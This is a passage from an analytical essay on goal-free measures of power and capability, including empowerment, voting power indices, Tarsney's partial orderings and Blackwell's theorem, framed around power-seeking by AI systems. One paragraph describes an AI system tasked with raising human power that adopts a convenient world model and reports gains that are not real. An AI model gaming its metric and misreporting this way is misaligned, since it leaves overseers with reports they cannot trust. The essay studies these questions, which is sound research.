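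Garrabrant's measure of disturbance has the same problem with a robot that fiddles with a lamp, and it can't discount the lamp without a goal. The result for the switches can be defended, because 512 patterns of switching are more influence than 13 paths, and a person who liked making patterns would agree. The example therefore shows a fault only for someone who has already decided that the four rooms matter and the switches don't. But nearly everyone who wants a measure of human power has decided something of this kind.

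### Heitzig and Potham's measure

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as the set of states that satisfy it. A person's capability for a goal is 1 if the current state satisfies it and 0 if everything has ended without the goal being satisfied. Otherwise, it is a discount factor γ times the average capability at the next step. If γ is 0.9, a goal that the person is sure to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81. Individual power is log₂ of the sum of the person's squared capabilities across goals.

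Unlike empowerment, the calculation uses a model of how the person would actually behave, mistakes included. The paper shows that this leads to different advice about how many options to offer. Suppose each option on a menu leads to a different outcome, and a person who wants one of them is nine times as likely to pick it as to pick any other given option. With two options they get what they want 90% of the time, and with eight options 56% of the time. Ignoring the discount, the two measures compare as follows:

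| Options on the menu | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.34 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows, but individual power peaks at eight options and then falls, because a person facing 64 options picks the right one only an eighth of the time. Empowerment measures what someone could do with the menu if they made no mistakes, while individual power measures what this person would get from it. To calculate individual power, we need to know which goals to include and how the person would behave under each one.

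### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through goal revelation, the information that an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

floor based on individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

In the first step, an observer guesses the goal from the outcome. If the person ends up in the kitchen, the observer guesses that they wanted to be there. The more often people attain their goals, the more often this guess is right. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then gives a minimum for how much information the outcome must contain about the goal. The second step holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's own.

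Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and attains it 90% of the time, and that failure looks the same whichever goal the person has. The observer learns the goal with certainty in nine cases out of ten, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor is lower, at 0.53 bits, because it uses only the rate of correct guesses.

Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that pursuing either goal produces the outcome the other one needed. If the person keeps pressing the same buttons, they never get what they want, and the floor drops to zero. Revelation stays at 0.9 bits because the observer can still tell the two goals apart. Empowerment doesn't change either, and part of what it measures is the possibility that someone who noticed the swap could press the other button.

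None of the inequalities works in reverse, as the switchboard shows. But the chain makes empowerment useful to people who care about goals, because low empowerment limits how well anyone can do. Someone with 1 bit of empowerment can succeed at most about 81% of the time, averaged over any four mutually exclusive goals. With zero bits and two such goals, the limit is 50%. We can therefore use a goal-free number to prove that a position is weak for a whole family of goals, but not that it is strong.

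The proof assumes that this family is a finite list, that the observer considers all the goals on it equally likely, and that the person keeps the same goal throughout the period. It also assumes that no path satisfies two goals at once and that none of the goals is satisfied at the start. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which is the opposite of this last assumption.

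Ordinary goals often overlap, as when someone wants to be warm and to have tea. The paper can make goals mutually exclusive by counting only the first target a person reaches. Someone who crosses the hall to get to the kitchen then counts as having attained the hall and missed the kitchen. For goals that do overlap, the paper gives a second lower bound based on two averages: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals on the list a typical path satisfies. If there are eight goals, people attain theirs 90% of the time, and a typical path satisfies two, then goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. Both averages come from records of what people did and wanted, but they still depend on someone's list of goals.

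Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. From each state, a person could take eight actions leading to five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a goal. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments, compared with 2% by chance. Revelation and the floor had the same best state in 41.8%. So the measures are closely related when every outcome counts as a goal. Adding outcomes that aren't goals, like the patterns on the switchboard, can eliminate this overlap.

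### Counting what a system can produce

Empowerment describes a situation, so it leaves open whether skill also has a goal-free measure. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes one. The intelligence density of a system S is

density(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. C(S) is the length of the system's complete description, including its program and stored data.

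Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of all products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. A larger table has a lower density, because its length grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries. The usual written method needs about 800 bits, including the small table, and works for numbers of any length. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the method's density is about 6.6n ÷ 800, which is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 8.3 for thousand-digit ones. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if the number of its independent outputs grows without limit while its description stays the same length, so the written method counts as knowing multiplication, while the table has only memorised some of it.

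This captures a real difference between generalising and memorising. Choi also claims that the density measures the capacity behind goal achievement "without requiring goals to be specified", and that its definition "makes no reference to correctness". On Choi's account, a system that generalises but gets everything wrong is powerful but badly calibrated.

Suppose a program writes two numbers one after the other, so that 12 and 34 give 1234. For numbers of a fixed length, every pair gives a different output, and the program's description is much shorter than that of the written method of multiplication. The program therefore has a higher density by the formula, even though its output is almost never the product of the two numbers.

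Choi could reply that this program knows a different domain, that of joining numbers together, but that domain would then be partly defined by which answers are right. Choi relies on correctness elsewhere too. A source of truly random outputs technically meets the condition for knowing, and Choi calls correctness the "operative criterion" for whether a capacity is directed at a domain.

If we count only correct outputs, the joining program scores almost nothing at multiplication, as it should. But then someone has to say which outputs are correct, which sets a standard of success. In arithmetic that standard doesn't depend on anyone's desires, but it still depends on the task. Choi points out that 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems. The formula therefore needs no goal only if it counts every kind of variety. To measure success at multiplication, the tester has to supply a target,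 just as with a benchmark.

### Freedom as the number of options

Economists had a similar dispute about freedom of choice. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and proposed three conditions:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

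They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is by the number of options. By the first condition, having only tea offers as much freedom as having only coffee. By the third, we can add juice to both, so tea and juice offer as much freedom as coffee and juice. Having only juice also offers as much as having only milk, and adding coffee to both makes coffee and juice equal to coffee and milk. So tea and juice offer as much freedom as coffee and milk, and the same argument works for any two pairs. The second condition ranks pairs above single options, and repeating these steps extends the result to larger sets. In a world without chance, empowerment gives the same ranking, because it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can choose.

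Amartya Sen replied that we can't judge freedom without considering how people value their options. It would be strange to say that someone choosing among three things she considers dreadful has as much freedom as someone choosing among three she considers excellent. He rejected the first condition for the same reason. A person who can only do something she hates is less free than one who can only do what she would have chosen anyway.

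Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, quotes Sen as saying that freedom concerns what a person can do, and not just the utility that results. For Braham, power is the ability to force an outcome, freedom is the absence of anything that prevents you from doing or having something, and success is getting what you want. A good reason not to measure power by satisfaction is that a slave whose wishes always match his master's is always successful but may have no power.

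There is also a positive argument for counting options without valuing them. Braham cites Isaiah Berlin's remark that a man struggling against his chains need not know how he will use his freedom. The man has a reason to want options in general, though a weaker one if he already knows that all the new options are dreadful. Counting therefore makes most sense, and Sen's objection is weakest, when we don't yet know what people will want.

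### Whether voting power depends on preferences

In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Braham and Holler (2005) argue that a measure of voting power cannot use the voters' preferences, which correspond to goals here. They distinguish a game form, which specifies what each player can do and what results, from a game, which also includes what the players want. They argue that power belongs to the game form alone, because it is a potential and would no longer be an ability if it depended on what people wanted.

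The best-known measure of this kind, the Penrose–Banzhaf index, is the probability that a voter's decision changes the result when everyone else votes at random. Suppose the three members of a committee, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. C can change the result only when A votes for the proposal and B votes against it. This happens a quarter of the time if A and B vote at random, so C's index is 1/4. B's index is also 1/4, although B has 49 times as many votes as C, and A's is 3/4.

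Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, find it odd that engineers use the same formula to measure how important a component is to the reliability of a machine. People differ from components because they anticipate one another. What other people want affects what they will do, and this determines the results among which a given voter can really choose. In the committee, C's position depends heavily on how A's preferences relate to B's:

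| How A and B vote | How often C can decide the result |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1/4 |
| Always the same way | Never |
| Always in opposite ways | 1/2 |

The table doesn't use C's own preferences. Napel and Widgrén argue that these can also matter, because other people respond to them. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. How much he could buy with his oil money depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and machine parts, so his options changed when they believed his aims had changed.

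Napel and Widgrén also doubt that anyone can separate what a person can't do from what a person won't do. Braham and Holler would remove "arrive by lift" from the options of someone with a phobia of lifts, but keep it for someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén reply that a strong dislike shades into a phobia, so there is no natural point at which the option disappears.

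The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that power is not the utility a person gets from the result, and that once we know which results are open to a voter, we can measure the voter's power over them without using preferences. Some measures do make the link that Braham and Holler object to. Nurmi writes in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices* that preference-based indices equate a voter's power with how close the results come to the voter's ideal, and that they can mislead as badly as the classic ones. Such an index would give a high score to Braham's contented slave. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) nevertheless return to their own index, which includes preferences along with the rules and the players' strategies.

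Napel and Widgrén's argument about other people's behaviour applies to empowerment too. The person in front of the switchboard has 9 bits of empowerment under one of the robot's policies and 3.70 under the other, and the robot's policy presumably depends on what the robot is for. Calculating an agent's empowerment doesn't require knowing that agent's goal, but when other agents are present, it does require predicting what they will do, and that prediction may depend on their goals.

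### Which outcomes count as different

Every measure in this section counts something, so someone has to decide when two things count as one. Pattanaik and Xu noticed this problem in their own third condition. Being able to travel only by train offers as much freedom as being able to travel only in a blue car. If we add a red car to both, the condition implies that a train and a red car offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. Most people would say the train and the red car offer more, because the colour of a car makes hardly any difference to a journey.

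Choi illustrates the same problem with the phrases "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog". A text compression program would rate them as almost identical, while a poet might find them very different. Choi's solution is an ideal judge with unlimited computing power, who detects every difference. This removes disagreements between judges, but it counts even the differences that nobody cares about. Choi's claim that the broad pattern of growth is the same for all judges is more convincing. This pattern helps to distinguish a system that generalises from one that memorises, but not to compare two systems that both generalise.

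In voting, the choice of cases can change the measured power even when everybody agrees on the rules. The Penrose–Banzhaf index treats the four combinations of votes by A and B as equally likely, which gives C a power of 1/4. The Shapley–Shubik index, another classic measure, in effect treats zero, one and two votes in favour from A and B as equally likely. The chance that exactly one of them is in favour is then 1/3, and C decides the outcome in only one of the two equally likely ways this can happen, so C's power falls to 1/6.

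*More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* makes this kind of objection to measuring power in the European Union. When researchers spread probability evenly over the possible states of the world, their conclusions "depend heavily on the partition of these states". Napel and Widgrén note that physicists use the same two ways of counting for different kinds of particles. Physicists can test whether swapping two particles produces a new state, but an analyst who knows nothing about the voters has no such test.

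As with POWER, changing the level of detail in a description can reverse a ranking by empowerment. Suppose one robot can hang up each of three coats or put it in a box, for eight possible results. Another has only a sock, which it can put in a drawer or leave on any of fifteen floor tiles. If we record only whether each object is in its proper place, the first robot has 3 bits and the second has 1. If we also record the tile, the first still has 3 bits but the second has 4. Each comparison uses the same rule to describe both robots' rooms, and the robots are the same in both comparisons.

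Describing everything as finely as possible doesn't help, just as it didn't for POWER when we included every button press. Suppose each button leaves its own slight trace, such as warmer air around a particular motor. If we count these traces, a robot with eight buttons has 9 bits over three steps even in a locked cupboard, which is the most it could have anywhere. We have to ignore some of the differences the robot makes to distinguish a free robot from a trapped one.

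A less arbitrary way to decide is to count two outcomes as different only if the agent's sensors can tell them apart. Empowerment can do this by using later observations in place of states. We can establish what a camera can distinguish without asking what anybody wants. This works well for a single agent, or for several with the same sensors. It can mislead when we compare agents with different sensors, because a robot that gets a sharper camera gains empowerment without being able to do anything new.

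Where sensors don't settle how outcomes are described, choosing a description involves a judgement about what matters. If we record only whether the sock is in its drawer, we leave out any goal that depends on which tile it is on. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes the connection with goals more exact by comparing empowerment with individual power when each possible outcome is a separate goal, the person makes no mistakes, and capabilities are added up without being squared. Individual power is then at least as high as empowerment, and if the person can choose among k outcomes with certainty, both are log₂ k bits. In that case, the list of outcomes in empowerment, the goal-free measure, plays the same role as the list of goals in individual power.

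This judgement is still much smaller than a preference ordering, because it determines which differences could matter but not which outcomes are better. The owners of the tidying robot and the strewing robot want opposite things, but both care whether the book, the cup and the sock are in their places, and neither cares about the warm air. They can therefore agree that the room offers 3 bits. A neighbour who cares only about the lamp has no reason to accept that figure as a measure of power over anything she cares about.

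The choice needs the most care when the system measuring power also has a stake in the result. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* warns that an AI system tasked with increasing human power might end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of the world. The later paper by Heitzig and Potham extends the warning to the model's level of detail and the choice of possible goals. Such a system could report that people had become more powerful only because it had started to distinguish more of the outcomes they could already bring about.

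## The view that capability has only a partial ordering when no goal is fixed

Empowerment counts the things an agent can do and gives a single number. Tarsney compares the agent's options directly instead of counting them, which leaves many pairs of situations unranked. He also proves that no method could rank every pair and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose.

Tarsney treats a situation as a point in a decision tree whose forks depend either on the agent's choices or on chance. He represents the situation by the set of all lotteries available to the agent at that point, including those it can create by tossing coins. He also assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes.

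Suppose the outcomes are tea, coffee and juice, and a drinks machine has a button for each. Pressing a button dispenses that drink 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. By choosing the probability of pressing each button, the user can get any lottery that gives every drink at least a 20% chance. If we draw each lottery as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents getting one of the drinks for certain, the available lotteries form a smaller triangle inside it.

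### Four ways of having more options

*Inclusion* is the simplest of Tarsney's relations. If the juice button breaks, the user can still get some of the old lotteries but no new ones, so the working machine gives more power. People whose favourite is tea or coffee lose nothing, but those whose favourite is juice are worse off. If each drink is equally likely to be the favourite and people toss a coin when indifferent, they choose the working machine two thirds of the time.

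*Interiority* is more demanding. It requires every lottery in the weaker situation to lie strictly inside the stronger situation's set, not on its edge. An older machine that dispenses the chosen drink only 50% of the time, and each of the others 25%, meets this condition relative to the 60% machine. Someone who values the drinks at 1, ½ and 0 gets 0.7 from the 60% machine and 0.625 from the older one. Anyone who isn't indifferent between all the drinks prefers the 60% machine, because they can improve on any lottery strictly inside its set by moving a little probability from a drink they like less to one they like more.

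Neither relation ranks a machine with only a tea button against one with only a juice button. If we know nothing about the user's tastes, it seems arbitrary to call either machine more powerful. *Permuted inclusion* therefore lets us swap the outcomes of one situation before checking whether the other includes it. Swapping tea and juice turns one machine into the other, so they count as equally powerful.

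Having more options in this permuted sense may not make a situation more attractive. In Tarsney's example, going up gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with 1/3 and juice with 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over tea, coffee and juice, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap tea and coffee in the lower branch, it contains the upper branch's lottery and an extra one. But juice has the same chance everywhere, so people who prefer tea to coffee go up and people who prefer coffee go down. The two groups are equally likely, and the extra lottery doesn't change which way anyone goes.

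*Permuted interiority* rules out such cases by requiring the swapped lotteries to lie strictly inside the larger set. Even this doesn't guarantee that everyone prefers the more powerful situation. Suppose one machine has no buttons and gives juice 60% of the time and tea or coffee 20% each. Another has three buttons:

| Button | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 15% | 15% |
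| Second | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Third | 55% | 15% | 30% |

After we swap tea and juice, the lottery from the machine without buttons lies in the middle of these three. The machine with buttons therefore has more power, but someone who wants only juice has a 60% chance of getting it from the machine without buttons and at most a 30% chance from the one with them.

Tarsney proves what each relation implies about a *random agent*, an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a goal distribution we don't know. To his two conditions of ignorance, symmetry (every permutation is equally likely) and regularity (nothing is ruled out in advance), he adds that there must be no chance that the agent is indifferent to everything. The proofs use different parts of these assumptions:

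| Relation | A random agent's choice of the more powerful situation | Assumption the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | More likely than the alternative | Regularity |
| Interiority | Certain | The agent isn't indifferent to everything |
| Permuted inclusion | At least as likely as the alternative | Symmetry |
| Permuted interiority | More likely than the alternative | Symmetry and regularity |

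### Birthday candles

J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without sacrificing anything, then it is worth having. Free birthday candles are also worth having, but nobody concludes from this that a superintelligent machine will collect them. Power in this sense also requires a goal, because an agent's ends determine both what helps it and what counts as a sacrifice.

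Tarsney quotes this complaint and considers whether it applies to inclusion and interiority. These relations don't refer to the agent's own ends, but he admits that the results are elementary. He replies that they also show something about what agents will give up for power. For example, rather than use the older machine, the person who gets 0.7 from the 60% machine and 0.625 from the older one would accept a risk of up to about 10.7% of simply being given their least favourite drink, if they could otherwise use the better machine. When one situation merely includes another, some agents would accept such a risk and others would accept none.

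Tarsney adds that the relations cover several things that people have separately claimed are useful for most goals. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which leads to much the same outcomes as being destroyed, so survival adds options. Free information can't remove any options, since the agent can ignore it. Money and energy may widen the options in every direction, although he considers this a looser fit.

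This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but having power is different from seeking it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* similarly objects that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them.

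Gallow also doubts that a longer menu is always better, since choosing takes effort and other people may resent those with more choices. Tarsney's framework can allow for this if we count the effort and resentment as part of the outcomes. The longer menu then doesn't include all the outcomes of the shorter one, so inclusion doesn't rank the two. This avoids a wrong ranking, but it also means that one menu rarely includes another in real situations. Tarsney says that most choices, if not all, close off some possibilities that the alternatives leave open.

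### A veto or a boost

Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. With a veto, it can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other three then has probability 1/3. With a boost, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has probability 1/6. The better choice depends on what the agent wants:

| Values of the four outcomes | Veto | Boost |
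|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent in the top row is content with anything but one bad outcome, so it prefers the veto, while an agent in the bottom row wants one particular outcome, so it prefers the boost. More generally, the veto is better exactly when the sum of the two middle values is greater than the sum of the best and worst values.

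Tarsney uses this kind of choice, for any number of outcomes, to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power meets two requirements for every goal distribution that satisfies his three conditions (Proposition 5). If one situation ranks at least as high as another, a random agent must be at least as likely to choose it as the other. If it ranks strictly higher, the agent must be more likely to choose it.

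The proof compares two populations of agents. In the first, nearly all agents are of the first type in the table, with the bad outcome equally likely to be any of the four, and they nearly always choose the veto. In the second, nearly all agents want a single outcome, which is also equally likely to be any of the four, and they nearly always choose the boost. Both populations can include a small share of agents with every other kind of goal, so neither violates Tarsney's conditions. Ranking either the veto or the boost higher is therefore wrong for one of the populations, and ranking them equal is wrong for both.

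A more specific goal distribution might not rank the veto against the boost. If the four values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a random agent is equally likely to choose either one, and gets an average value of 0.6 in each case. Choosing a distribution that favours one of them requires an assumption about how values are spread between the best and the worst outcomes. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived only from first principles will either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict choices.

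### An average over events

Tarsney gives an example of a measure that ranks everything. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "tea or coffee". The measure takes the highest probability the agent can give each event and averages these over all events. With four outcomes there are 16 events, including the impossible one that contains no outcomes and the certain one that contains all four. The veto gives a best probability of 1/3 for events with one outcome, 2/3 for those with two, and 1 for those with three. The boost gives 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Both averages are 31/48, or about 0.65.

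A small improvement to the boost breaks the tie. If it gives 52% to the chosen outcome and 16% to each of the others, its average rises to 0.66, so it ranks above the veto. Agents who want only to avoid one bad outcome still prefer the veto, which is worth 1 to them, while the improved boost is worth 0.84.

The average over events also assumes a distribution over goals. The probability of an event is the expected utility of someone who values every outcome in it at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Averaging over events is therefore the same as averaging over all such goals with equal weight. Like POWER, the measure gives a complete ordering because it fixes a weight for each goal.

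The same disagreement arises even if a measure of power doesn't have to predict anyone's choices. Tarsney wants to forecast what AI systems with unknown goals will do, while an engineer comparing two control panels doesn't. But if each panel serves some users better than the other does, a number that ranks one panel higher gives more weight to the users that panel suits.

### Almost absolute power

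The disagreement matters less when one of the options is extremely powerful. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no situation is better for any goal. Tarsney accepts that real agents are unlikely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Suppose near-absolute power lets an agent give any one of the four outcomes a 97% chance, leaving 1% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes prefers this to the boost, because the boost's lotteries lie strictly inside the set that near-absolute power offers. The veto and near-absolute power remain unranked, because only the veto can eliminate an outcome completely. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, an agent content with anything but one bad outcome gets 1 from the veto and 0.99 from near-absolute power. But the veto wins only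 if the two middle outcomes average more than about 0.985, which is true of about one agent in 2,000 if values are independent and uniform.

Tarsney therefore expects considerations of power to be more predictive for AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than for systems in a world with many competing powers. He adds that one agent's power, in his sense, needn't reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

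### When one forecast is better than another

Statisticians had found a similar partial ordering in the 1950s, when they asked which of two sources of information is more useful to someone whose decisions we don't know. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under this definition, one source is at least as informative as another if, in every decision problem, it allows all the combinations of expected losses that the other allows.

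For example, suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. The numbers in the table come from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, but the weather is only an illustration.

| Forecast | "Rain likely" | "Unclear" | "Rain unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a wet day | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Before a dry day | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Now suppose a newspaper prints only "rain" or "dry", and tosses a coin to choose between them whenever the original forecast is "unclear". The printed forecast is right 75% of the time. Statisticians call it a *garbling* of the original, because the newspaper made it from the original by adding randomness unrelated to the weather. Readers of the original could toss the coin themselves, so they can do at least as well as readers of the newspaper, whatever decision they face.

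They can't always do strictly better. Someone who only wants to guess the weather is right 75% of the time with either forecast. But an umbrella seller might have the option of renting a stall, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 4 if it doesn't. When the original forecast is "rain likely", the chance of rain is 6/7, so renting pays, and the forecast is worth 0.1 to the seller on average. With the newspaper's forecast, the chance of rain is never above 3/4, so the seller never rents and earns nothing.

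Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, which is harder to prove. If one source is at least as good as a second for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states of the world, such as wet and dry, but didn't know whether it held in general. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) then gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

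Tamuz (2026) explains in *The Value and Cost of Information* that the order is partial. Suppose a rival forecast also gives only "rain" or "dry" but is right 80% of the time. It is better than the three-way forecast for guessing the weather. But if the stall loses 5 on a dry day, the three-way forecast is still worth 0.05 to the seller, and the rival is worth nothing. Neither forecast is therefore a garbling of the other.

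*Inclusion* is closely related to this ordering. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) shows that a source improves in the garbling order exactly when it gives a decision maker access to a larger set of joint distributions over actions and states. If we treat each action-state pair as an outcome, these joint distributions are Tarsney's lotteries. His proof about inclusion also contains a general counterpart to Blackwell's converse. It shows that if one situation offers a lottery that another lacks, some utility function makes that lottery better than anything in the other situation. So one situation includes another exactly when it is at least as good for every goal, even though the definition of inclusion doesn't mention goals.

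Counting bits of information can't replace this comparison. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example that we can imagine as a host preparing for a visitor. The chance that nobody comes is 3/8, the chance of a visitor who wants tea is 3/8, and the chance of one who wants coffee is 1/4. The host prepares one drink and succeeds if a visitor comes and wants it. A doorman and a neighbour each give a one-word hint, "A" or "B":

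| What will happen | Doorman's chance of "A" | Neighbour's chance of "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 2/3 | 1 |
| Visitor wants tea | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Visitor wants coffee | 0 | 0 |

The neighbour's hint carries about 0.66 bits about what will happen, more than twice the doorman's 0.31. But the host succeeds half the time with the doorman's hint and only 3/8 of the time with the neighbour's. Most of the neighbour's extra information is about whether anyone is coming, which doesn't affect which drink the host should prepare.

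In one special case, a single number ranks information sources for every goal. Tamuz considers someone who receives many independent reports from the same kind of source about a world with two possible states. After enough reports, each new one multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by a roughly constant factor. This factor depends on the source but not on the decision, if there are finitely many options and a single best one in each state. It is about 0.79 for the three-way forecast and 0.80 for its rival, so with enough independent forecasts for the same day, the three-way kind is better for every such decision.

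The number of forecasts needed for the long-run ranking to hold still depends on the decision. For guessing the weather, the rival is ahead with one forecast of each kind, the three-way kind leads with two of each (82.5% to 80%), and the rival leads again with three (89.6% to 87.8%). Most agents get only a few chances at most things, so the long-run ranking is of limited help in comparing what they can do now.

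### Comparing agents goal by goal

We can apply the same idea to agents by calling one agent at least as capable as another if it does at least as well under every goal we give them. This avoids some of the choices that averages require. We don't have to weigh success at one goal against success at another, and rescaling a utility function can't change which agent is ahead, because it changes both agents' scores in the same way.

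Among the tidying robots, A ranks above B because it does better under all eight instructions. Robot C, which tidies whatever anyone tells it, can't be ranked against either. Being unranked is different from being equally capable, because C can't be equal to both A and B if A is more capable than B. The comparison also doesn't measure how much more capable A is than B.

To compare agents, we have to check whether each result matches the goal, as well as which lotteries are available. Suppose a contrary robot is as precise as A but aims for the opposite of every instruction. It can produce all the same results as A, yet it almost never does what it is told. A forecast that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because its reader can reverse it. The robot's owner could also reverse every instruction, but the robot would then succeed partly because of the owner's understanding.

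Someone also has to decide which goals to include. If we add the goal of using as little electricity as possible, and B uses less, A no longer ranks above B. If we allow goals about an agent's exact movements, we can always find one that suits the weaker agent, which is how Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. A useful comparison therefore needs a restricted list of goals, such as goals only about where the objects end up. Restricting the list means deciding that success at other things doesn't count, but it doesn't require saying how much each remaining goal matters.

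A longer list of instructions makes a ranking harder to get but more informative. If two agents were equally likely to lead under each instruction, and their results under different instructions were unrelated, the same agent would lead under all eight with probability 1/128. An agent that leads under all eight is therefore probably better at something every instruction requires, such as gripping objects or understanding what people say.

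This test works well only for retargetable agents, since others may never adopt the goals we give them.

### Letting environments vote

One way to rank the remaining pairs is by election. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) and *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treat each environment as a vote for the agent that collects more reward in it, or for a tie, regardless of the size of the lead. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* argues that the size of a lead means little because any environment has an equivalent one with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000.

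If each of the eight instructions has one vote, A beats C by seven to one. But a simple majority can't reliably rank agents, because it can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The two papers therefore use an *ultrafilter*, a rule from mathematical logic that specifies which groups of voters are decisive. For any group, either it or everyone outside it is decisive, but not both. Adding voters to a decisive group leaves it decisive, and the voters shared by two decisive groups are also decisive. This last condition prevents cycles. If one decisive group puts A above B and another puts B above C, the voters in both groups put A above C, and they are decisive too.

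The result is a complete ranking with no weights or utility scales, but it depends heavily on which ultrafilter we choose. With finitely many environments, the conditions can hold only if a single environment decides every comparison. If we choose the instruction to put everything away, C ranks first, and if we choose any other, A does. With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters give no single environment this role, but they ignore the results from any finite number of environments, and so from every test anyone could carry out. One agent ranks at least as high as another under every ultrafilter only if it does at least as well in every environment.

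## Whether a goal can be inferred from behaviour before power is measured

Comparing agents goal by goal requires giving them goals, and many systems have goals that nobody chose or wrote down. A measurer could instead infer such a system's goal from its behaviour, then calculate its power relative to that goal. But every outcome ranks first in some ordering. Suppose a rock could equally well have lain in any of a million places on a beach. If we look at where it lies and then rank that place above all the others, the rock scores 19.9 bits of optimization power. Thirty flips of a fair coin score 30 bits if we rank the string that came up above every other string.

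The same problem arises for systems that respond to their surroundings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a policy is deterministic (it never chooses at random) if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some combination of environment and success condition. A machine that always presses the same button is therefore perfectly rational for some goal in some environment.

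### Paying for the goal

Yudkowsky raises the coin example himself in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asking how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers with a version of Occam's razor that compares message lengths. On this view, mentioning a mind is useful only if, once we know what it wants and how powerful it is, we need a shorter description of what happens.

Sending the results of thirty coin flips takes 30 bits. We could instead say that a mind wanted a particular string of results and always gets what it wants. The flips would then need no further description, but specifying the string would still take 30 bits, because there are 2³⁰ possible strings, and saying that the mind exists would take a few more. This makes the message longer, so positing a goal doesn't help describe the flips.

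A goal that applies many times can pay for itself. Suppose a robot works in the household where each object ends up in its place half the time anyway. Over ten evenings, we find an object in its place 27 times out of 30. The goal-based message below names one of the eight possible arrangements as the target and one of eight possible success rates:

| Part of the message | Without a goal | With a goal |
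|---|---|---|
| Which arrangement the robot wants | – | 3 bits |
| How often it succeeds with each object | – | 3 bits |
| What happened to each object | 30 bits | 14.1 bits |
| Total | 30 bits | 20.1 bits |

Including the goal saves 9.9 bits, so it is worthwhile if saying that something in the room is pursuing a goal takes fewer than 9.9 bits. Yudkowsky calls the surplus an "epistemic profit". If the robot maintains the same success rate for a hundred evenings, the figure in the second-to-last row falls by about 159 bits instead of 16, while the number of bits needed to describe the goal stays the same.

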